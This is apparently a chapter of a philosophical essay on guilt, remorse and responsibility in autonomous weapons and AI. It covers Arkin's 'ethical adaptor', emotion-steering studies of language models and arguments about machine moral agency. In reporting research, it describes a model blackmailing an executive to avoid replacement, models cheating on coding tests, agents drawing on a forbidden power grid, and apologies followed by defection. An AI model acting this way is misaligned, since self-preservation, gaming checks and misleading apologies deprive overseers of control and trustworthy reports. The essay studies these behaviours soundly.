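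Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, objects to treating responsibility as a technical requirement that engineers can build into a weapon. She notes that the word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and she sees responsibility as a relationship in which people who use force treat those they harm as humans to whom they owe an answer. The origin of a word can't settle what we owe one another, but her idea fits the case of the officer, who might owe the couple's relatives an answer that a certificate of legal compliance would not provide. Defenders of autonomous weapons could reply that a commander who sends a machine could still meet the relatives and answer for what it did.

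### Heller's reply

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that Schwarz and Renic never explain why machines that don't understand the horror of death would make war more violent. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers. If machines never reach that standard, he says, he will gladly join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but he suspects that no evidence would change his opponents' minds.

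He has a similar answer to the worry about people who click "accept". He thinks Israel's reliance on Lavender gives significant cause for concern, and that automation bias is real and powerful. But he argues that this bias does harm only when the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. When they are accurate, the danger is that people will wrongly overrule them.

This is a fair challenge, and Renic and Schwarz's history doesn't meet it, because it doesn't compare similar wars with and without such systems. Heller's answer works less well when the orders are wrong. An accurate machine under Trapp's orders would have found every Jewish person in Józefów. The law forbids such orders, and Heller's standard would prohibit a machine that carried them out. But a government that intends a massacre won't apply his standard, and with such a machine it would no longer need to worry about men who refuse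 to take part.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), by Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, answers another opponent of autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow, who argues that they fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. Jenkins and Purves hold that autonomous weapons don't really differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery shell can't respect anyone either. Schwarz and Renic answer a similar point from Heller by saying that soldiers who fire into an area without knowing who is there still understand what it means to kill. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon understands this too, but has less idea of who will die, and perhaps more time before it happens in which to stop thinking about it.

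### Fisher's knife

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to make killing harder to bear in *Preventing Nuclear War* (1981), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A military officer follows the US president everywhere with a case that the president would need to launch nuclear weapons. Fisher suggested implanting a capsule containing the launch codes next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a large butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands.

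The president would then see a victim, do the killing himself and have nobody else to blame. Fisher wanted him to understand what an innocent death is before he ordered millions of them. He reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and he "might never push the button."

Failing to feel the deaths is at least as likely to distort a president's judgment as feeling them, though Fisher's friends assumed that a president who doesn't feel them is thinking clearly. Nobody can picture ten million deaths, and a president who speaks only of targets and options may hardly try. The knife would help most when a president ordered a launch out of anger, to look strong, or because advisers had made it seem routine. Policemen in Battalion 101 hardened as they went on killing, but a president would presumably use the knife only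 once and so couldn't get used to it.

But the knife would deter a justified launch just as well as an unjustified one. If a limited nuclear strike were the only way to save many more lives than it took, a president who couldn't stab an innocent person would let those people die, like the parents who refuse a vaccine because it kills a few of the children it would protect. The stabbing would also be just as horrifying whether the launch was going to kill a thousand people or a hundred million, so the horror can't help a president tell a smaller wrong from a larger one.

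Even a crude obstacle like the knife could be worthwhile if nearly every nuclear launch it blocked would have been a terrible mistake. But it could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy who thought the president couldn't use the knife might be less afraid to strike first. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that a president will order a mistaken launch in the next ten years, and that the knife would stop half of such launches. It would then reduce the chance of a mistaken launch by 1 in 400. If it also raised the chance of an enemy attack over the same period by more than 1 in 400, it would make nuclear war more likely overall.

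The knife poses a problem even when retaliation would be pointless. If an enemy had already destroyed American cities, killing millions of its civilians in return might achieve nothing, and the knife would rightly stop a president from doing it. But the enemy may have held off until then because it expected him to retaliate. Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. The knife would interfere with that intention long before anyone had to act on it.

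It would also hold back the wrong presidents. A president with a strong aversion to violence might be unable to kill even in the rare case where a launch was right, while one who felt little about killing could do it without much trouble. Voters who wanted a credible deterrent would then have a reason to prefer a candidate who could stab an innocent person.

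## Attempts to program guilt into machines

Roger Fisher's proposal to make a president kill someone with a knife before launching nuclear weapons could only restrain a president who already hated killing. An autonomous weapon has no such feeling, so engineers who want it to hold back like a guilty person have to program that restraint. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam tried this in 2009 with the ethical adaptor, which disables a robot's weapons as a number called guilt rises.

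The adaptor is an old prototype, and most current work on emotion in machines concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. But the adaptor's designers published their formula and a complete calculation, so anyone can check what their version of guilt responds to.

### The ethical adaptor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe two safeguards for an armed robot. Before the robot fires, the ethical governor forecasts the damage and blocks the attack unless coded rules of war permit it. The adaptor does its work afterwards:

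1. The robot estimates the damage it actually did, using its own sensors, reports from troops on the ground and any other intelligence.
2. The adaptor compares this with the forecast, separately for noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. If the actual figure exceeds the forecast by more than a margin the designer has chosen, the adaptor calculates an amount of guilt. With a margin of zero, one unforeseen casualty is enough.
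3. It adds this amount to a running total, which can't fall during the mission.
4. Each class of weapon has a threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the total passes a threshold, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission.
5. When the total reaches a maximum, the adaptor disables every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance.

Criticism from the robot's operators can also raise the total. An operator can override the adaptor, but has to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an external review. Without an override, the weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission.

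The formula for each new amount of guilt is:

Guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*), where *β* = *σ*₁*β*₁ + *σ*₂*β*₂ + *σ*₃*β*₃ + *σ*₄*β*₄ + *τ*

- *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. The more important the mission, the lower it is.
- *β* (beta) is the power of the whole situation to induce guilt.
- *θ* (theta) is the robot's own guilt threshold, which someone sets before the mission. A higher *θ* means less guilt from the same event.
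- *β*₁ to *β*₄ measure four kinds of harm: friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed.
- *σ*₁ to *σ*₄ (sigma) are the weights of those four harms.
- *τ* (tau) is an extra amount that comes from the operator.

Arkin and colleagues adapted this from a model that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck published in 2003 to predict how likely a person is to feel guilty. In that model, *a* × (*β* − *θ*) gives the logarithm of the odds of guilt, so a result of 0 means a 50 per cent chance and a result of 2 means about 88 per cent. In the adaptor, the same expression gives an amount of guilt, which is a different quantity. Nearly everyone might feel guilty about forgetting to thank a host, for example, but only slightly.

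### What the number measures

In the published example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy troops. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. In the first zone it bombs an enemy unit, having forecast no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops nearby then find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot's sensors detect that it badly damaged a civilian building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75. The calculation leaves out *θ* and *τ*, which amounts to setting both at zero:

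0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The scale runs to 100. Arkin and colleagues also give the scaling factors for missions of low and high importance, from which one can work out what the same event would have scored there:

| Harm | Amount | Weight | Low importance (*a* = 1) | Medium (*a* = 0.75) | High (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
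| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond the allowance | 1 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Building damage beyond the allowance | 1 | 25 | 25 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| Total | | | 77 | 57.75 | 38.5 |

Both amounts are 1 because the robot had predicted no harm and a low level of harm occurred, which is a difference of one level. They are not counts of people or buildings.

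The total of 57.75 passes the threshold for the bombs, so the helicopter has to use its missiles against the next target. That attack also harms more noncombatants than the robot had forecast, which raises the total to 100, and the adaptor disables all the weapons.

The two deaths themselves contribute 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the failure to predict what the bomb would do. If the robot had correctly forecast two deaths and a ruined building, and the governor had allowed the attack because the target was important enough, the adaptor would have found no excess damage and added no guilt. Even if it had run the calculation, the deaths would have added only 1.5 points. At that rate, a robot on a mission of medium importance could kill 133 people, all of them foreseen and permitted, before reaching the maximum.

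The number therefore measures failed forecasts. Arkin and colleagues intended this, since they write that guilt should result only from unintended effects. That makes sense if guilt serves only to stop errors from recurring, because a correct forecast leaves no error to fix. But the officer foresaw that the couple would probably die, so the adaptor would record almost no guilt in the case where guilt seems most fitting.

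The scaling factor is harder to defend, because a mission's importance doesn't change how many people died or how wrong the robot's forecast was, and it doesn't make the robot more reliable. Importance presumably halves the score because a commander may not want a robot to lose its weapons in the middle of a vital mission. But by including it in the score, the designers confused how badly the robot did with how cautious the commander can be.

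The weights also embody a moral view. One friendly casualty produces maximum guilt on any mission, while one noncombatant casualty adds at most a single point unless it exceeds the allowance. (An infinite weight also needs special treatment in the software, because zero times infinity has no defined value.)

The score also depends on whether anyone is there to report the harm. In the example, the robot detected the damaged building but relied on nearby troops to report the deaths. Without their reports, it would have scored 18.75, a third of the published figure. An army that sends robots to places where it has no soldiers would often lack such reports.

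Still, the adaptor has a practical use. An unexpectedly bad result suggests that the robot's assessment of the area it is attacking is wrong, and using smaller weapons until someone finds out why is a sensible precaution. Arkin and colleagues rightly say that being able to lay down arms after unexpected events is better than having no such mechanism, though smaller weapons won't help much if the robot has misidentified farmers as soldiers.

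They assigned the prototype's weights arbitrarily, call the numbers placeholders, and ran the system only in simulation. They hadn't yet built the part that would turn a review of the mission into new rules for the robot. In a footnote, they say that "guilt" refers only to a variable and by no means implies that the robot has any inner sense of guilt.

At most, the adaptor has functional guilt, an internal state that affects behaviour in some of the ways guilt does, whether or not the machine feels anything. It reproduces only a small part of guilt's effect on behaviour, since it can't confess or make amends. Arkin and colleagues knew of a model by David Amodio and others in which guilt first makes people avoid those they have wronged, then draws them back when they have a chance to make amends. Arkin's team preferred Smits and De Boeck's model, partly because it has a threshold.

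They found too few models of compassion to program it directly, but they argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. By the same reasoning, a driver who slows down outside a school only to avoid a fine would be showing compassion for the children. Arkin also hoped to add remorse to robots that care for children or elderly people. A person who feels remorse keeps thinking about the victim, but the adaptor stores only a total.

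### A guilt variable for language models

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave a similar variable to language models acting as agents in a simulation. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. The researchers warned the models in their instructions that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it was "a major ethical violation".

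Without the guilt variable, some of the 11 models hardly ever used the grid, while others used it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when they already had enough power to survive. Almost none of them shared power.

The guilt variable rose whenever an agent used the grid, and a second variable, for satisfaction, rose when it shared power or joined the others. When either variable passed a threshold, the program added a written description of the agent's state to the model's prompt for its next move. According to Mohammadi and Yavari, this reduced use of the grid by up to 54 per cent and increased cooperation by more than 1,000 per cent. The second figure is so large mainly because there had been very little cooperation before. Some agents also apologised and transferred power to others, though nobody had told them to.

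Unlike Arkin's robot, these agents did attempt repairs, but the variable affected them only through the text they read. A language model learns from human writing, in which characters who feel guilty often apologise and make amends, so a model that reads a description of its own guilt is likely to continue in the same way. The description may therefore have worked as a hint about how to behave. Testing whether guilt itself made the difference would require comparing the description with an equally forceful message that only repeated the rule about the grid. A model can also disregard a description of guilt, whereas a robot can't fire a missile that its software has disabled.

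### When guilt survives competition

All four agents in each of those simulations were copies of one model, but agents from rival developers might compete, and one that repents could lose to one that doesn't. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, studied this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated agents play a game repeatedly and tend to copy the strategies of those that score better.

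The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by a larger amount, *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, each player gains 1 when both cooperate and nothing when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. Each player therefore does better by defecting in any single round, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

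*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* also explains the general version of the guilt model, in which an agent's guilt level starts at zero and rises by one after each act the agent counts as wrong. Once the level reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can lower it by apologising or punishing itself, at a cost of *γ* (gamma) for each unit. Cimpeanu and colleagues compare agents with an infinite threshold, who never incur this cost, with agents who incur it as soon as they have defected. Some agents in the second group then switch to cooperating, and others keep defecting.

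They also distinguish two kinds of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt takes the penalty whatever its partner has done, while one with social guilt takes it unless the partner has also defected and shows no guilt. The socially guilty agent has to find out what its partner feels, which lowers its payoff by an extra *γ*s.

The difference matters when a guilty agent meets an unrepentant defector. Suppose they play 10 rounds and *γ* is 1. The agent with non-social guilt defects in the first round, loses 1 point for its guilt, then cooperates nine times while its partner keeps defecting. It ends with −10 points and the defector with 18. An agent with social guilt sees that its partner isn't sorry and goes on defecting, so it loses only the points deducted for checking, which total 1 over the 10 rounds if *γ*s is 0.1. When two agents with social guilt meet, both defect once, lose points for guilt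 and then cooperate, and each ends with 7.9.

In large populations where anyone can meet anyone, social guilt has the advantage over unrepentant defection if:

*γ* + (*Ω* + 1) × *γ*s < (*Ω* − 1) × (*b* − *c*)

Here *Ω* (omega) is the number of rounds. With the numbers above, the left side is 2.1 and the right side is 9, so social guilt wins. Non-social guilt always loses to unrepentant defection in such populations, and it didn't survive there in the simulations.

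The guilt penalty, *γ*, also has to be the right size. If it were only 0.5, an agent could defect again and lose 0.5 to guilt instead of losing 1 by cooperating, and agents who felt guilty without changing their behavior would do well. A very high *γ* made it easier for unrepentant defectors to succeed. In well-mixed populations, social guilt did best when *γ* was about equal to *c*, the amount an agent loses by cooperating.

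Even then its success wasn't secure. In a population of agents with social guilt, an agent with non-social guilt gets the same cooperation without using resources to check on its partners. These agents can spread, and unrepentant defectors can then exploit them. But when agents played only with their neighbours in a network, guilty agents formed clusters that gave them some protection. Non-social guilt could then survive too, especially in networks where a few agents had very many connections.

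Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that designers might build guilt into artificial agents to encourage cooperation. Designers would not have to wait for guilt to evolve, but the exploitation problem remains if customers choose whichever agents win the most.

These models are less useful for understanding guilt about killing. In the case of the house with the rocket crew, social guilt would roughly match the verdict of traditional just war theory, with no guilt owed to attackers who aren't sorry and some owed to the couple. But guilt helps players in these games because the same two meet again, and someone who has been killed can't cooperate later. If the players meet only once (*Ω* = 1), the right side of the inequality is zero, so guilt loses if it lowers a player's score by any amount. The models may help explain why people feel guilty towards partners and friends, which fits Roy Baumeister's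 finding about close relationships, but they give no reason to expect a self-interested agent to keep its guilt about killing strangers.

### Apologies without a cost

In the models of Cimpeanu and colleagues, an agent that shows guilt always gives up some of its payoff. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes agents that fake guilt. Players in its model sometimes defect by mistake. Guilt-prone players then apologise, and they forgive others who apologise. Fakers also apologise, but they defect again as soon as their partner forgives them.

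Each player in their game earns 2 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3. Suppose 20 rounds remain after someone has defected. For a guilt-prone player, a successful apology turns 20 rounds of mutual defection into 20 rounds of cooperation, a gain of 20 points. A faker gains 2 points by defecting again in the next round, then has to apologise again. If each apology deducts 5 points from the player who makes it, the guilt-prone player still gains 15 and the faker loses 3. If it deducts nothing, both gain by apologising, and the partner can't tell them apart.

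Guilty apology can evolve if apologizing requires a sacrifice, or if guilt is hard to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor note that people have no standard facial expression or posture for guilt, so even human guilt can partly be faked.

A chatbot loses nothing by apologizing, and because it learned from countless human apologies, it can write a convincing one whatever it does next. The apology might mean more if the company also gave a refund, or if the system lost access to the tool it had misused. Arkin's robot loses the use of its bombs in this way, although it doesn't apologize.

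In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on their apologies. They told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages, the agents chose whether to cooperate in the next round. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

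Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then defected even when the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, agents could add compensation to an apology. For example, if one agent had a penalty of 0 and the other a penalty of 10, the first could take over 5 of the 10 points. When an agent defected against a cooperating partner and then offered compensation, both agents went on to cooperate if they ran on GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not if they ran on Claude or Mistral.

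The compensation left no agent with a worse score, because the game ended after the next choice and the adjusted penalties served only as information for that choice. Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that a mismatch between an apology and the next move doesn't prove deceit. But it does mean that a user can't safely predict what a model will do from its apology.

### Emotion representations in language models

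Researchers can also study a language model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including "guilty", "ashamed" and "remorseful", without naming the emotion or using synonyms for it. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. Then they subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The result for each emotion is a vector, a list of numbers that describes a direction in the model's internal activity.

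The vectors responded to meaning as well as words. The "guilty" vector became active when a user wrote that they had forgotten their mother's birthday and she had found out they were at a party. It also made the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". The inclusion of "shame" suggests that the model separates guilt from shame no more cleanly than ordinary speakers do.

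To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model worked, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it equally slightly towards "calm" reduced it to zero. The researchers had to use an early version of the model, because the released one too often recognised that it was in a test.

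In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they strongly boosted it. In one example, boosting "desperate" led the model to cheat, but its written reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation.

The result closest to moral anxiety came from weakening "nervous" in the model. Blackmail became more common, and the model justified itself confidently, with few of the moral reservations it otherwise expressed. This resembles Charlie Kurth's claim that anxiety makes people stop and question what they are about to do. But weakening "nervous" may simply make the model write as a bolder character, and bold characters in fiction often break rules.

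These results suggest that giving a machine something like distress won't necessarily make it behave better. Both more desperation and less nervousness made the model behave worse, so the kind of distress matters. The blackmail results that Sofroniew and colleagues describe cover emotions such as desperation, calm, anger and nervousness. They don't show whether a stronger "guilty" vector would keep a model from harming someone, or make it hide what it had done, as ashamed people often do.

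Other research suggests such representations are common. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that language models represent emotions in consistent directions across several languages and sets of texts, and that researchers can use those directions to change the emotional tone of what a model processes. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of steering had the expected effect in all nine small models tested. The smallest was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Few people would credit GPT-2 with feelings, so finding a steerable emotion direction in a larger model is weak evidence that the larger model has any.

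### Internal states, self-reports and feelings

Researchers can measure and change an emotion vector, which is an internal state, whereas an apology is a self-report about such a state. Neither establishes that the machine feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that these don't imply any subjective experience.

A model's self-report can be wrong about its internal state. In the coding test, researchers changed the state and no sign of the change appeared in the text. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares the motives that models express with a reading of their internal activity. The expressed motives were clearly more virtuous than the internal reading in some conditions, with no significant difference in others. An internal reading can also mislead, since researchers have to decide what a pattern of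 activity represents. But it has the advantage that they can alter the pattern and see whether behaviour changes.

Training can widen the gap between what a model expresses and its internal states. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a developer who trains a model to stop expressing negative emotions may only teach it to conceal the underlying states. Training a model to express remorse carries the opposite risk, that it will produce the right words without a matching state. The researchers suggest monitoring the emotion vectors directly and calling in a person when one such as "desperate" becomes unusually strong. Arkin's adaptor also used a threshold, but its designers chose what its guilt value responded to, while the vectors come from what the model learned.

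The vectors also differ from human guilt in how long they last and whom they concern. They mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a state that stayed with a character throughout a conversation and found no convincing one, although a model can use earlier text to reactivate the same emotion. The model also uses the same vectors for the user, for people in stories and for itself, so an active "guilty" vector may mean only that someone in the text has done something wrong. An officer's guilt about the couple concerns what that officer did and may still be there ten years later.

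Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary on the Anthropic study, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains. Inferring from brains to models is just as uncertain. If the "guilty" vector became active after a model had helped to choose a target, it might not do what guilt does in a person. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen and weaken the vector and see whether this affected how carefully the model chose its next target or how readily it admitted its mistake.

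## Whether moral judgement requires the capacity for guilt

Some philosophers would deny that a weapon could make a moral judgement even if it had an internal state that did everything guilt does for a person's behaviour. Part of their objection is that the weapon might reach the verdicts of a good officer without understanding what makes them right, just as a pocket calculator adds without understanding arithmetic. "Moral judgement" can mean a correct verdict, or it can mean a decision by someone who understands what is at stake and can answer for it. A machine might be capable of correct verdicts even if it could never answer for them.

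### Adam and the app

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do all they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He downloads an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

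Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks Adam is foolish, and most readers will probably agree. Nobody would say the same of Brian, another of his characters, who uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost. If Brian's app makes a mistake, he can tell himself that he did the sensible thing. If Adam comes to think that his choice was wrong, his remorse will be about what he decided, not about what the app calculated. Sparrow takes his explanation from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but Adam's problem is Adam's. The argument goes roughly as follows:

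1. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who stays responsible for the decision whoever gives advice.
2. A dilemma can belong to someone in this way only if it makes sense to think that they might feel remorse over it.
3. It makes no sense to think this of a machine, at least for the foreseeable future.
4. So a machine can't face a moral dilemma of its own, and nothing it does counts as acting ethically.

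Adam's case supports the first premise well. But much of Adam's fault lies in his relief, and he would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a real panel of ethicists, obeyed them and slept soundly. The case therefore shows that he can't hand his decision over to anyone, but not that the app advised him badly.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story to illustrate this. In the new version, Adam is distressed and short of time, and has thought of tossing a coin. Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices, offers to help him work out what he should do given his own values and his father's. Adam accepts, knowing he will have to live with the result. This Adam seems much less open to criticism. But Gogoshin admits that Hal needn't have any values of its own, so the example is better evidence that a machine can be a useful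 adviser than that it can be a moral agent.

Gogoshin also questions the link between morality and remorse. People may need remorse because it punishes and reforms them after they act badly, and because imagining guilt beforehand deters them. Most human wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, and a machine that reliably followed its own advice would have less such wrongdoing to correct. This is a good reply if remorse matters because of its effects. But Sparrow thinks it matters because someone who could never feel remorse hasn't really made the decision their own.

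Sparrow defends the third premise by asking what it would take to believe in a machine's remorse. We would have to be able to imagine its life "blighted by guilt" or changed by forgiveness. We would also have to be able to tell real remorse from a sham, and he thinks this would require the machine to have a face and body about as expressive as ours. That requirement seems too strong, because human guilt has no standard expression and people often believe in remorse that they know only from a letter. Sparrow could reply that we believe the letter because we know what sort of creature wrote it. But then the requirement is a life like ours, and some readers will think that whether a machine feels anything doesn't depend on what we can tell from outside. They won't accept that lacking such a life shows a machine can't feel remorse.

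Sparrow's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that machines can do better or worse at goals people set for them, and that their choices can have better or worse consequences. But he argues that designers and users do all the ethics involved, and that they are responsible even for what they couldn't foresee. If so, whoever launches an autonomous weapon over the rocket crew's district has made the decision about the couple in the back room without knowing they exist.

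### The Turing Triage Test

In an earlier paper, *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow used similar ideas to ask when destroying a machine would be as bad as killing a person. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine counts as intelligent if people conversing with it in writing can't tell it from a human. Sparrow imagines a hospital with an AI that passes this test. The power fails, and the doctor in charge can keep only one of two patients alive. Then the supply drops further, and she has to choose between the surviving patient and the AI, which is begging her not to switch it off and will never work again if she does. Sparrow says machines will have the moral standing of people when the second decision is as hard for her as the first.

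He doubts that any machine will pass. We can easily imagine a doctor haunted for years by the patient she let die, but he finds it hard to make sense of someone being haunted like that by a machine she switched off.

The test creates a problem for anyone who hopes to build a weapon that feels real remorse. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites a point from another of Sparrow's papers, *Killer Robots* (2007). Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers, but if a robot could suffer in a way that mattered to us, sending it into battle would only put a different victim at risk. A machine with the feelings of a troubled officer might be fit to decide whether to kill, but it would be wrong to treat it as equipment.

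### Understanding pain

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the "zombies" of philosophy, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A zombie would apologise, weep at films and give to charity without feeling anything. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and argues that it couldn't. She thinks the same reasoning applies to algorithms:

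1. A moral agent has to be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that something would hurt somebody.
2. Nobody can act for such a reason without understanding why it matters.
3. Understanding why it matters takes some experience of pleasure and pain.
4. Algorithms have no such experience.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping. The person's aching arms are a reason for a neighbour to help. For the robot, she says, they only trigger an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them.

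Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they provide a partial test of the third premise. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). These patients tended to underestimate how much an injury would hurt when they had only a description or a film clip without the victim's reactions, but they judged pain from people's faces about as well as anyone else. So people can learn a good deal about pain without having felt it, although they miss some of it. This doesn't refute Véliz, who requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, because these patients know grief, fear and disappointment. But it suggests that experience might improve moral understanding by degrees, rather than being a requirement for having any.

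Véliz's account of how algorithms work is also out of date. She wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. A user can now often get a language model to drop a plan by pointing out who the plan would hurt. She could reply that the words merely change what the model computes next. That may be true, but she could no longer support it by saying that algorithms don't respond to arguments.

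Her worry about instructions is more convincing. Suppose a programmer wants a machine to avoid causing suffering and tells it not to make people cry. The machine will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will always be another case that nobody thought of, and a machine that tracks crying has no way to detect that the rule was meant to prevent suffering.

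Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that moral judgement requires guilt. A dog can feel pain, and nobody holds it morally responsible. Véliz says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion might be necessary too. She supports the claim about moral emotions with evidence from psychopaths.

### What psychopaths know and what they do

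Véliz describes psychopaths as people who can report what others think is right and wrong but have no moral convictions themselves. If that is accurate, psychopaths are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether people can make moral judgements without guilt.

Early results suggested that psychopaths make poor moral judgements. In the 1995 paper that set out his theory of how children come to dislike hurting others, James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others. Most people, including young children, think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. The psychopaths did not make this distinction. Oddly, they treated nearly everything as seriously wrong, perhaps to impress whoever might read the results.

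In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told 109 prison inmates how many of the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, so that calling everything wrong no longer helped. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest at identifying those acts. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) reached a similar result with trolley-style dilemmas in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*.

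In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (2012), Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find a difference. They divided 24 psychopathic inmates by how prone they were to anxiety. Only the twelve with little anxiety were more willing than other inmates to endorse hurting someone directly to save more people. This fits the idea that anxiety holds people back, though the group was small.

People with little or no guilt seem to give mostly ordinary answers to moral questions. They learned those answers in a society of people who do feel guilt, so the studies don't show that a whole society could have worked them out without guilt, but a machine would learn from the same society.

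Psychopaths behave much worse than their answers to moral questions would suggest. In *Psychopathy and recidivism* (1998), James Hemphill and colleagues reviewed studies of released prisoners and found that psychopaths were about four times as likely as others to commit a violent offence within a year. The gap is too large to ignore, though the finding is partly circular because the usual checklist for psychopathy gives points for a criminal past.

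Psychopaths who know the right answer may do the wrong thing partly because they have selfish goals, and not only because they lack guilt. A weapon may have no such goals. *In Cold Blood* (Woodworth and Porter, 2002) studied 125 Canadians who had killed someone. About 93 per cent of the psychopaths' killings were mainly a means to some goal, such as money or revenge, compared with 48 per cent of killings by the other offenders. A machine without selfish goals could act on the correct answer even if it felt no guilt.

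That reply works only if the machine has no competing goals. Véliz discusses Steve Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. She objects to calling these tendencies "drives", since the system wouldn't feel them, but that lack of feeling wouldn't make its victims any better off. The early version of Claude that resorted to blackmail when it learned it would be replaced behaved as if it had something to lose, whether or not it felt anything. A weapon rewarded for confirmed kills might likewise have an incentive to count doubtful cases as confirmed. The comparison with psychopaths therefore fails for a machine that does only what a good commander would want, but becomes more apt the further the machine's goals drift from that.

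### Killing for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, makes two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however good the engineering gets. A Philosophical Disquisitions post, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), reconstructs the first, which is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could write that judgement down as a complete set of principles, and many philosophers think they can't. The post replies that a machine could instead learn from a large number of examples. That reply is stronger now, because nobody wrote down the principles that today's language models apply.

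The other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. It is wrong in one respect to send someone to kill who can't do it for the right reasons, even if they will choose the right targets.
2. An autonomous weapon can't act for reasons at all.
3. So it is wrong in one respect to send one to kill, however accurate it is.

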